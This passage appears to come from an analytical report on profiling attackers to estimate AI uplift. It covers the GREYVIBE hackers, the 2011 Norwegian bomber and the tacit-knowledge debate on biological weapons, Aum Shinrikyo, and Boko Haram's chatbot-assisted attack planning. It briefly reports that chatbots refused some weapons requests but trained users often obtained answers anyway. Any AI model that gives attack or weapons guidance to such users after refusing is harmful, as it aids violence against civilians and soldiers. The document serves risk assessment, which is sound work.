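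For AI, these biases have opposite effects. AI use is new and exciting, so a company that finds it will probably report it, perhaps prominently. But much of it leaves no trace on the victim's computer. For example, the victim's sensors can't detect an attacker asking a chatbot to explain an error message. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of how attackers use AI, depends on the fact that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". GREYVIBE's images also contained such artifacts. The new AI codes will therefore tend to over-represent careless users, and an analyst who relied on them might conclude that AI mostly attracts incompetent attackers. The codes are also still incomplete, as Anthropic found for autonomous action by AI when it mapped 832 accounts to ATT&CK.

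### Adding skill, money and time

Even a complete and accurate list of GREYVIBE's techniques would leave out how badly the group made its tools, because ATT&CK records that a group made a tool but not how well. The group made its own malicious programs for Windows and Android, which looks impressive in a profile. But design flaws in LegionRelay exposed part of the group's control system, and WithSecure used them to watch the operators for an extended period. Someone also uploaded unfinished versions of the group's tools to VirusTotal, a public website where security companies look for new malware. Hassan Nejad rates the group as only low to moderately sophisticated, and told SecurityWeek that what set it apart was "not raw technical skill, but operational ambition powered by AI".

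An estimate of uplift depends on the attacker's existing skill, which Cisco Talos found had a large effect on what attackers could accomplish with AI. Novices made malicious tools with limited capabilities and success, while advanced users built far more complex ones. Two groups with identical technique codes could therefore gain very different amounts from the same model.

Zhang's scheme records such differences with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. Zhang designed it for hypothetical attackers, but it also works for real ones, and it allows a range of tiers where the evidence is unclear. The table applies the scheme to GREYVIBE, using judgments based on Hassan Nejad's account.

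| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | GREYVIBE | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing services | Extends what the field thinks possible | 1 to 3 of 5 | Used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram; may also have built workflows around them |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | 2 to 4 of 5 | Malware worked but had serious flaws |
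| Organizational capacity | One to four people doing everything | 100 or more, with institutional memory | Unknown | No estimate of the number of members |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | 3 of 4 | Ran its own control servers and fake websites |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Unknown | No figures for spending |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | 5 of 5 | Active from August 2025 until at least March 2026 |

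The table's main advantage over a list of techniques is that it shows what is missing. A reader can see at once that nothing is known about GREYVIBE's finances or size, which a long list of codes would not reveal.

Prior domain knowledge, which Zhang defines as what the attacker knows independently of AI, is the hardest attribute to judge, and AI has made it harder. Custom malware used to be good evidence that somebody in a group could write it, but now it may show only that somebody could describe it to a chatbot. Hassan Nejad thinks AI probably helped GREYVIBE fill gaps in its abilities, but also suspects, with low to moderate confidence, that the group includes current or former cybercriminals. We can't tell from the finished program whether the group could already write such tools, in which case AI mainly saved it time, or couldn't, in which case AI may have made the campaign possible.

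Other researchers combine the attributes into a single scale. RAND, a US research organization, defined five levels of operational capacity for a study of how to protect AI models from theft. In Zhang's summary, the levels are (1) amateurs, (2) skilled professionals seizing an opportunity, (3) cybercrime syndicates and insiders, (4) routine operations by the leading state-level hacking institutions, and (5) the highest-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions. The levels also specify resources. The second, for example, is one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

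Separate attributes are better than a ladder for profiling one attacker. A ladder is easier to remember than six scores and works well for deciding how strong a defense should be, but it assumes that skill, money and patience rise together, and in GREYVIBE they apparently didn't. The group has kept going far longer than a few weeks, which suggests at least the third level, but it has made blunders that a professional at the second level probably wouldn't. Averaging the two would hide the group's interesting combination of persistence and limited skill.

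Zhang's tiers have weaknesses too. The time tiers rest partly on Mandiant's figures for how long intruders stay inside a network before they are detected, a median of 14 days in 2025. As Zhang acknowledges, this is different from how long the attackers prepared. Zhang's own examples are also debatable. Zhang puts the invented microbiologist, who has little experience with AI beyond basic consumer services, in the second tier for technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models. The first tier seems to fit better. Zhang assessed the scheme against a published checklist for designing taxonomies, but the checklist doesn't cover whether two analysts would put the same attacker in the same tier. Until that is tested, analysts should give their reason for each placement so that others can challenge it.

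### A list for physical attacks

No public taxonomy of attacks with bombs, guns or poison is as developed as ATT&CK. Large terrorism databases mostly describe whole incidents, for example by weapon and target, rather than the steps that led to them. MITRE's approach is spreading beyond hacking. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes work at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense to document how fraudsters and malicious insiders operate, but both are still very different from someone building a bomb in a garage.

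Without a shared taxonomy of physical attack techniques, every analyst invents their own categories. One profile might have a single entry for "preparation" where another separates raising money, learning a method, buying materials, building the device and watching the target. A shared list would let analysts add up the cases to see where most plots fail, which would help to locate the bottleneck. It would also let AI developers connect a test result to a step that real attackers have struggled with.

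The first objection to a shared list of techniques is that criminals could use it to plan attacks. Strom and colleagues recommend ATT&CK to security testers as "a research roadmap" for finding actions that common defenses may miss, and a criminal could use it the same way. In cybersecurity, that risk is probably worth taking, because each technique comes with advice on detecting it and, where possible, preventing it, and thousands of companies can act on that advice within days. A list of ways to attack a crowd would help far fewer defenders, because places like train stations can't change their defenses that quickly. An organized list could also be more useful to an attacker than the scattered reports behind it, even if every item was already public.

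Attacks with chemical or biological weapons are also so rare that many entries in a list of their techniques would rest on one case, whereas Malpedia links to more than 15,000 reports on hackers. Analysts couldn't learn how common a technique is from an entry based on one case, and a reader could identify the case and look up the details.

Keeping the whole list secret would reduce the risk of misuse but make the codes harder for outsiders to check or compare. Zhang sees the same drawback in secrecy about AI evaluations.

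One compromise would be to split the list by ATT&CK's levels. The public version could contain the goals and very broad techniques, such as "bought materials legally" or "asked a chatbot about purchases", while trusted reviewers hold the sub-techniques and procedures. Police released roughly the same level of detail about the Las Vegas explosion, so the public version would give attackers almost nothing new.

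Broad codes can, however, hide the bottleneck. "Built an explosive device" would cover both the truck in Las Vegas, which barely damaged the hotel, and a bomb that destroyed a building. Each entry therefore needs a field for the outcome, with values such as "worked", "partly worked", "failed" and "unknown". Recording the outcome gives an imitator no instructions, but it lets the analyst separate what an attacker tried from what the attacker could do.

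## A profile built from a manifesto: the Norwegian attacker of 2011

On July 22, 2011, a Norwegian extremist killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo's government district, then 69 more at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. The same day, he emailed a manifesto of more than 1,500 pages, which includes an account of how he prepared. Fourteen years later, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND used that account to argue that AI developers underestimate the danger of biological weapons. The attacker had no language model, and there is no evidence that he could have made a biological weapon, so Brent and McKelvey are inferring a lot from one profile.

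### From one bomber to biological weapons

The argument is about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into written instructions. A baker who can tell by touch when dough is ready has some. If making a biological weapon takes a lot of tacit knowledge, a chatbot that supplies only text will be of limited use to a novice, and AI developers can take some comfort from that. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that they shouldn't. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

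1. A man without scientific training completed demanding technical work by learning from written sources and solving problems as they came up.
2. That work was more complex than the laboratory work people do with animal viruses.
3. So tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier to biological weapons than safety assessments assume, and a language model can put much of what a novice needs into words.
4. Assessments that rely on the barrier therefore understate the risk from AI.

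The second step connects explosives to biology, and the rest depends on it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a review from the University of Virginia, reports that Brent and McKelvey devote a chapter to the attacker's technical work and assert that this work "easily exceeds" the virus work in complexity.

Brent and McKelvey also reviewed efforts to write down how scientists construct pathogens, and they questioned three AI models from 2024, which they found could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Today's models are much stronger, so the quality of the text is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But Brent and McKelvey held these conversations themselves, so they did not test what a novice could do with the models' answers.

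RAND published the final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), in December with a softer summary. The June abstract contained the claim that assessments "mistakenly assume" that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. In the December summary, the stated aim is only to "challenge the importance" of that knowledge.

### What the record shows

The evidence on this attacker is better than a manifesto usually provides, because he survived and a court examined his account. Oslo District Court's *Verdict and Sentence in the Anders Breivik Trial* (2012) is the kind of final ruling that Gill ranks among the most reliable sources. Most of the table below comes from the court's findings on his schooling, money and preparations, as carried on the website Famous Trials. The grades use the NATO scale and are again judgments.

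| Part of the profile | What the evidence shows | Main source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Left secondary school in the final year without a diploma | Court | A2 |
| Learning | Taught himself, largely from the internet | Manifesto | C3 |
| Time | Practical preparations from 2009, including about ten months of buying supplies for the bomb and several weeks of making it | Court, from police evidence and his own testimony | A1 |
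| Money | Savings and shares from earlier businesses, then ten credit cards | Court | A2 |
| Problem-solving | Repeatedly found and fixed faults without a teacher | Manifesto; police confirmed the end result | C2 |
| Helpers | Claimed to belong to a network of militants | Manifesto; the court found no sign of the network | D5 |

The manifesto is the attacker's own account, but it is more trustworthy than most manifestos on the technical work. He described the process to the police, who checked his description, carried out a test explosion and concluded that he had told the truth. In the same manifesto, he described an order of knights with members across Europe. The police concluded that it most probably did not exist, and he later admitted that his description had been pompous. A single reliability grade for the whole document would therefore be wrong about one of these claims.

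The police confirmed what he made, but no one observed how he learned to make it. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he wrote partly as a guide for others, so he had a reason to make the work look manageable to ordinary readers. He may also have exaggerated his difficulties to look heroic. In *The Dynamics of a Terrorist Targeting Process*, a review of a book on the case, Feldman (2015) also describes him as having "no previous knowledge" of explosives. The first step of the argument is therefore well supported on what he made, but less so on how quickly and easily he learned to make it.

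### A man chosen because he succeeded

Brent and McKelvey could study this man because his bomb worked. Someone who tried the same thing and gave up after a month would probably have left no manifesto, and no researcher would have written a chapter about them.

Suppose a thousand people try something difficult and each has a one in a thousand chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If each has a one in ten chance, at least one success is practically certain. Either way, a researcher will probably find a successful case to write about, so finding one is weak evidence of how likely each person was to succeed.

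He was also lucky. The official inquiry's *22 July Gjorv Commission Report Summary in English* found that the security service had received a tip about his purchases and could have become aware of him before the attacks, though it did not conclude that the service should have stopped him. *From Thinking to Acting* (Hemmingby and Bjørgo, 2016) also concludes that coincidence and luck, both good and bad, affected the operation. If police had arrested him that spring, his case would be recorded as a failed plot, even though his skills would have been nearly the same.

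His circumstances were also unusual, mainly because his money gave him time. Between 2002 and 2006 he took in about 3.7 million kroner, roughly half a million dollars, by selling fake diplomas. His savings let him go without a job for five years, and he lived with his mother for most of that time. By April 2011 his Norwegian bank accounts were empty and he was living on credit cards with a combined limit of 235,000 kroner, or about $42,000. His practical preparations took more than two years, whereas the highest tier for patience in Zhang's scheme starts at six months. He also set up a company as cover for his purchases.

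AI developers' descriptions of a "novice" mostly leave out this kind of patience. The Norwegian was a novice in that he lacked training, but a novice with a job and only a free weekend is a very different attacker, and we can't infer from this profile what such a person would achieve.

Even he carried out only a small part of what he had in mind. *Terrorist target selection* (Bjørgo, 2018) reports that he considered more than 65 targets, made concrete plans for about a third of them and attacked two. The lower bound on his capability should be based on the two attacks he carried out.

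The inference from explosives to biology is the weakest. Complex tasks require different skills, and a mechanic who can rebuild an engine may be unable to keep an orchid alive. Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the attacker's manifesto advocates using biological weapons, but no evidence has emerged that he could produce one. This doesn't show that he would have failed, since there is no sign that he seriously tried, but it leaves the profile without evidence of his ability in biology.

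### Aum Shinrikyo, the opposite case

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group behind the 1995 sarin attack, did seriously try to make biological weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and Bleek reports that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. In 1990 and 1993, members sprayed material they hoped was deadly at targets in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, it harmed nobody.

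Most of what outsiders know about this program comes from Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study based on interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, saw hands-on skill as a major difference between biological and chemical weapons. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while people with the right training can make chemical weapons by following the recipe. He also noted that the program's leading expert knew viruses and not bacteria. If skill doesn't carry over easily between two branches of microbiology, it is even less likely to carry over from explosives to microbiology.

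Bleek thinks Aum struggled as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult. Its failure therefore doesn't show that a lack of tacit knowledge would have stopped the Norwegian. Aum's members went into mass production without evidence that the earlier steps had worked. CNAS adds that leaders exaggerated their progress to please the group's founder, and that fear of the police made them shelve the work several times. The Norwegian worked alone, so he had no superior to mislead, and by his own account he noticed when something had gone wrong and tried again. He might therefore have avoided some of Aum's mistakes despite knowing far less science.

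Aum's failure also involved bacteria and a bacterial toxin, while Brent and McKelvey tested AI models on a virus, so the failure doesn't directly contradict their findings.

Comparing Aum's biological and chemical weapons programs is more useful. Under the same leader and with the same need for secrecy, the group failed with biological weapons and then killed 20 people in two attacks with a chemical one. The comparison isn't perfect because the two programs needed different specialists, but it counts against the assumption that success in demanding chemistry predicts success in biology.

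An analyst can conclude little from either case. The Norwegian and Aum differed in field, size, training, management and luck, and one success and one failure aren't enough to tell which difference mattered. Even if Aum were a random sample of groups like it, a single failure would rule out only a success rate above 95 percent by the usual statistical standard. Bleek also advises caution in generalizing from a case as odd as Aum.

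### What one success can refute

Brent and McKelvey could reply that their argument doesn't depend on attackers like the Norwegian being common. One person who did demanding technical work without formal training is enough to disprove the claim that nobody can, however lucky or unusual that person was.

This reply is sound but limited. The case refutes the claim that an untrained person working alone can never master such work, but it refutes the same claim about biological weapons only if the comparison with virus work holds. It also doesn't show how often such people succeed, which someone assessing an AI model needs to know. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes a passage in which McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, accept that some people and groups "do face barriers", such as access to the right laboratories, but argue that these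 barriers are breaking down.

A better reply is that even rare successes may be worth worrying about when one of them could start a pandemic. For example, if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and AI raises attempts from 100 to 10,000 without changing that rate, expected successes rise from 0.1 to 10. The logic is sound, but these numbers are invented, and we can't estimate the real ones from one attacker's history.

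### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" means. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey treat it as knowledge people can't easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once somebody does. They then break it down into separate abilities that a language model might be able to explain.

Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, objects that this covers only one kind of knowledge. Some personal skill is unconscious, so an experienced scientist may not know which habits make an experiment work. Other knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when the team splits up. Still other knowledge is part of how an organization works. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no single person can have all of it.

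The main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years. The whole effort took five years, even with written instructions and state support.

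Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that a novice can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect advice doesn't give anyone laboratory skills, because it is only text. Turning an organism into a weapon takes further stages of work, each requiring its own skills. In an interview described by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley adds that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology doesn't easily become expertise in weapons.

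Other skeptics make similar arguments. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, writes that tacit skills mattered in past state and non-state programs, and considers AI-assisted biological weapons a distant possibility. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, stress that obtaining information is only an early stage, and cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They found that language models added little risk, but they relied on studies of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the finding is a poor guide to current models.

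The Soviet example has limits too. The factory's staff were trying to produce a weapon for a superpower's arsenal, and a terrorist might settle for much less. They also spent three of the five years experimenting, which suggests that people can build missing skills by trial and error if they have enough time.

The Norwegian seems to have done the same on a small scale. His notes, as the Virginia review describes them, show that following instructions wasn't enough and that he had to choose between alternatives and deal with unexpected problems. On Ouagrham-Gormley's definition, he acquired some tacit knowledge by practice, without a teacher. That reading fits the evidence at least as well as Brent and McKelvey's, and it changes the question about AI to how much a model speeds up practice. We can measure that in laboratory trials with novices, but not from a manifesto written in 2011.

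### A baseline without AI

The profile does show that by 2011, a determined person with no scientific training, enough savings and more than two years could use the internet to learn and complete demanding technical work alone. An assessment that assumes no novice could do this is wrong in at least one case. For attacks like his, an AI developer can't count the whole result as uplift, because he achieved it with older tools.

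Stronger evidence that online text and persistence were enough leaves less room for AI to have improved this man's chances. His case may show that the danger was already greater than people thought, but Brent and McKelvey have to rely on their other evidence to show that AI increases it.

A model might still have saved him time. Making the bomb took several weeks, so halving that time would have shortened a project of more than two years only slightly. Help with learning might have saved him more, or let a less patient person finish, but the court's findings don't separate the time he spent learning from the rest.

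Outsiders also can't easily find out whether other attackers get stuck at the same steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors' technical bottlenecks in biological weapons is confidential to prevent misuse.

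## A profile built from interviews: Boko Haram's use of AI

The Norwegian attacker had no language model, so his case can only help set a baseline. Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, has used several language models. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* on July 10, 2026. Former members told her in detail how the movement organized its use of AI, but their accounts can't establish how much the AI helped.

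### The people Juelich interviewed

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They came from Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the global Islamic State (ISIS) network, and its rival faction JAS, which many people still call Boko Haram. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement ended in 2024.

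Such people seldom talk to researchers. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich explains that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still had to work hard to build trust. The 27 people she interviewed had all left the movement, survived, and agreed to talk to her, so they are not a random sample.

Press accounts disagree about when the interviews happened. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026, while France 24 puts the last ones in mid-2025. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024. Some writers have probably confused the dates of the interviews with the dates of the AI use. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report by the news agency AFP, says the accounts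 cover AI use in 2023 and 2024, and that one man could also describe 2025. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, dates the latest use to mid-2025 and the interviews to the year before publication. The dates of use matter more for a profile because they determine which models the group had.

### Training, AI units and daily use

Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives ran repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. HSToday reports that about 30 to 50 people attended one session, including leaders and chosen fighters from across ISWAP's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, demonstrated chatbots and helped with problems afterwards. A former commander told Juelich that he first saw OpenAI's logo at one of these sessions. JAS also received training, but from different jihadist contacts.

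Both factions then set up dedicated AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. A former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. The difference could reflect one unusually large unit or an imprecise memory. The units included engineers and weapons specialists. They asked chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts abroad.

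Ordinary fighters generally weren't allowed to use the chatbots. They passed questions up to a commander or an AI unit and received answers back down. An interviewee who typed the questions saw the chatbot's answers firsthand, but a fighter who received orders knows only what a commander attributed to AI. The commander could also have claimed that his own idea came from AI.

Interviewees said AI helped with planning, logistics and secrecy before attacks, suggested tactical adjustments during them, and helped commanders review afterwards what had gone wrong. Former members also said it had helped them with captured weapons and made their explosives more powerful. Chatbots sometimes refused such requests, but trained users said they could often get answers anyway. The study did not test whether users could still do this.

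One former fighter gave an example of what the reviews changed. The group had sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60 of them. He said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes more sense. A chatbot may well have prompted the change, but experienced commanders might have drawn the same conclusion from the deaths of almost a third of the force.

### A six-attribute profile of ISWAP

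The factions are rivals with separate trainers, so each should have its own profile. The table below covers ISWAP and uses the six attributes from Zhang's scheme. "Observed" means people outside the group recorded the evidence, "reported" means former members described it to Juelich, and "inferred" means the entry is a judgment based on the other evidence.

Samuel (2025) found in *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* that ISWAP had overrun at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025. ISS's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* counts over 200 attacks and at least 500 deaths since the start of that year's offensive.

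| Attribute | ISWAP | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | 1 of 5 | Trained users put questions to commercial chatbots | Reported |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 to 4 of 5, for conventional fighting only | Specialists in the AI units; many captured bases | Inferred |
| Organizational capacity | Highest tier | Sent 200 fighters on one attack; trained leaders from across its territory | Reported |
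| Operational infrastructure | 3 to 4 of 4 | Controls territory and runs camps there | Inferred |
| Financial capacity | Unknown, but above the lowest tier | No budget available; a force of this size costs far more than $1,000 | Inferred |
| Time horizon | 5 of 5 | Still overrunning bases in 2025, about two years after the AI training began | Observed for the attacks, reported for the training |

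The only observed evidence in the table is about ISWAP's attacks. Everything about the group's use of AI comes from the interviews, so an error in the interviews would affect the part of the profile that matters most for estimating uplift.

The six attributes also leave out outside help. ISWAP's score of 1 out of 5 for skill with AI doesn't reflect its foreign trainers, who bring equipment and answer questions afterwards. Few beginners with a chatbot have that support. A profile of a group like this should record outside support and whether the group could manage without it. ISWAP may be able to by now, since its AI units train commanders themselves.

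The scores also depend on whom the analyst counts as the actor. An AI unit of ten people has far less organizational capacity than the whole faction. The unit's skill affects what the group can get out of a chatbot, but carrying out the advice may take mechanics, drivers and hundreds of fighters.

### The motorcycle jumps

The best-known episode in the study began when a defensive trench stopped an attack on a military base. The fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film. According to Arise News, a former commander told Juelich that they asked AI how to do this and gave it details such as the type of motorcycle and the distance. They received a list of steps. Mechanics then altered the motorcycles, and fighters practiced. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Ingram,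 a commentator who summarized the study, writes that the group then took the base.

AI contributed to only one part of this. The idea came from the film, the mechanics could already modify an engine, and the riders learned to jump by practicing. Ouagrham-Gormley's point that text doesn't give anyone laboratory skills also applies to riding motorcycles. If the 26 riders in The Decoder's figures were the only ones, 69 percent of them died. Practice was apparently the hardest step, and the group completed it because it was willing to lose that many people.

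Another former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI provides accuracy. In this case, 18 people died through trial and error even though the group had AI's advice. Their deaths don't prove the advice was bad. Ingram writes that the riders had filled their practice trenches with broken glass and fire, which may account for some of the deaths, and even more riders might have died without the advice.

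The uplift depends on what the group would have done without a chatbot, and several answers are plausible:

- It might have worked out the jump anyway, from online videos and its own mechanics. The uplift would then be the time and lives that the advice saved, if it saved any.
- It might have given up on the jump and taken the base in some other way, or attacked a different base. The uplift would then be close to zero, and the 18 deaths might make it negative.
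- It might have dropped the idea as a film stunt if a chatbot had not made it seem feasible. The uplift would then be the capture of the base.

The third answer is easy to overlook because the chatbot would have added more confidence than knowledge. The former commander's story is consistent with all three answers, so it isn't enough to establish whether AI made a large difference or none.

Juelich told AFP that jihadists have long been able to learn from the internet and experienced commanders, but that step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions are new. A video of a stunt rider doesn't explain how to clear a particular trench on a particular motorcycle. That is a good reason to expect some uplift from AI here, though ISWAP had mechanics, and a capable mechanic can answer specific questions too.

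Better evidence could narrow the range. The chat log would show whether the answer contained anything the mechanics didn't know, and the mechanics could say which changes they made because of it. Dates for the failed attack, the first question and the first successful jump would show how long the project took. It would also help to know how many of the 16 bases overrun in early 2025 had trenches, and how the fighters got past them. If ISWAP usually managed without jumping, the jump probably made little difference to what it could do. Evidence of how JAS and armed groups elsewhere have dealt with trenches without asking a chatbot would help for the same reason.

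### How far to trust the accounts

Former members have reasons to distort their accounts. Those who return home need officials and neighbors to trust them, a problem central to XCEPT's research project on reintegration, *Trust and the governance of counterinsurgency in Africa’s Lake Chad Basin*. They may prefer to say that a machine or a foreign trainer supplied the expertise. Others may enjoy telling an exciting story to a researcher who has come to hear about AI. But the interviewees also described failed attacks and heavy losses, which people who only wanted to impress would probably have left out.

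Former members of both factions described dedicated units and outside training. Their agreement makes these accounts more credible, because members of rival factions have less opportunity to copy each other's stories. But the 27 interviewees may not all be independent sources, since several may have heard about the motorcycles from the same commander.

Honest interviewees may also misremember. Most of the events were probably a year or more in the past when Juelich asked about them. People tend to remember advice that preceded a victory better than advice that made no difference, so their accounts may overstate how often AI helped.

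Chat logs would help with both problems, but the study has none. According to DW, an expert told the British parliament that court filings increasingly contain suspects' conversations with language models. In the Las Vegas case, police recovered such a conversation but didn't publish the model's answers. Any surviving logs from Nigeria are on the group's laptops or with the AI companies. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that interviews like Juelich's are "not perfect" on their own but could become very valuable when combined with companies' data and classified intelligence.

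The interviews also lack a comparison group. All the interviewees came from factions that had adopted AI, and ISWAP's successes in 2025 could have had many other causes, including weaknesses in the army it was fighting. The access rules might allow a rough comparison, since some camps presumably received a laptop before others. But leaders probably gave the first laptops to their best units, which would have done better anyway.

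According to HSToday, the study doesn't measure exactly how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Some later accounts are less careful. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that chatbots "directly improved" the group's capabilities. ASIS International treats the interviews as evidence of uplift and quotes the report's argument that several improvements together can enable operations that no single improvement could. That argument is compatible with HSToday's more cautious summary, because a group might make the same improvements without AI, only more slowly.

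Most of the use took place in 2024, with models far less capable than today's. A group with the same training and discipline could probably get more useful advice from a current model that was willing to answer. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how such a group organizes its use of AI than of what it would gain now.

### What interviews add to press and court files

How a group organizes its AI use is hard to learn from public sources other than interviews. WithSecure spent months investigating GREYVIBE and published no estimate of how many members it had. Juelich's interviewees could describe who was allowed to ask questions, who paid for the accounts and how an answer reached the front line. These details affect uplift. If only a few trained people have access, a fighter may have to wait for an answer, but a specialist checks it before anyone acts on it. That partly answers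 Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that novices can't tell when a model's advice is wrong.

The interviews also provide evidence of why members used AI. Courts judge whether the accused intended a crime, but have little reason to ask why they preferred a chatbot to a manual. Former members talked about accuracy and losing fewer fighters, and the study takes its title from one commander's hope that AI would help as God had. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI has remained conventional. These statements are weak evidence of what the group can do, but they help in estimating what it might try if it became more capable.

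Accounts of failed attempts, which news stories seldom report, may be the most valuable thing the interviews add. Juelich's interviewees described the trench that stopped an attack, the 60 deaths and the fatal practice jumps. An analyst can use these failures to locate the bottleneck, which a list of successful techniques would not show. The record is still incomplete because the 18 riders who died could not be interviewed.

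### Beyond propaganda

Before the study, many experts thought that jihadist groups used AI mainly to produce propaganda, disinformation and recruitment material. An article in Fortune (2025), for example, described militant groups using AI to make realistic photos and videos. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses.

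That view was reasonable given the evidence, but the evidence was one-sided. France 24 explains that researchers had mostly relied on traces the groups left online, in forums and on Telegram. Propaganda is meant to be seen, but outsiders have no way to find a question typed into a laptop in a remote camp. Researchers who looked only online would have found mostly propaganda even if the groups spent most of their time on other things.

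Juelich's study shows that at least one movement also used AI for military work and built an organization around it. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Klein describes AI as a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective but does not create new forms of terrorism. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes a shift from propaganda tool to operational adviser. "Shift" may be the wrong word, because the military use goes back to 2023 and part of what changed in 2026 was how much outsiders knew about it.

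The study doesn't show that military use has overtaken propaganda, since Juelich didn't measure how much the group used AI for each. It also doesn't show how common such use is elsewhere. Juelich argues that similar training has likely reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organization spreads technical skills across its provinces. This is plausible, especially since JAS found trainers outside that network. But an affiliate that received the same laptops might lack ISWAP's mechanics, territory or tolerance for losses, and the laptops would then provide quite different benefits.

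## Turning a profile into an estimate of uplift

The chatbot's contribution to ISWAP's motorcycle jump could plausibly have ranged from nothing to the capture of a base. To put numbers on such a range, an analyst needs a measure of uplift, a chance of success for each step of the attack, and a rule for combining those chances. A profile can supply some of these numbers, but the rest have to come from experiments, databases of past plots and expert judgment.

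### Differences and ratios

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p₀ at the baseline and p₁ with a given model. The analyst can express uplift as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁ / p₀.

The ratio and the difference can rank attackers in opposite orders. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 4 percent and a chemist's from 40 to 60 percent, the novice has the higher ratio (4 against 1.5) but the chemist has the larger difference (20 percentage points against 3). In a hundred attempts, such chemists would have 20 extra successes and such novices 3, so the novices would add more successes only if they made more than about seven times as many attempts.

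Some studies report an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of chances. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on hard biology problems than novices with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and over 17 percent with language models, so the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5 and the difference is about 12 percentage points.

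### A four-step attack

A hypothetical attack has four necessary steps: planning, learning the method, hands-on work and reaching the target. At baseline, the attacker's chances of success at these steps are 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The chance of completing the whole attack is the product, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.072, or 7.2 percent.

Now suppose AI raises planning to 0.9 and learning to 0.6 but doesn't affect the other steps. The product becomes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.162, or 16.2 percent. That is 2.25 times the original 7.2 percent, a gain of 9 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from learning, since better planning alone would have raised the total only to 8.1 percent.

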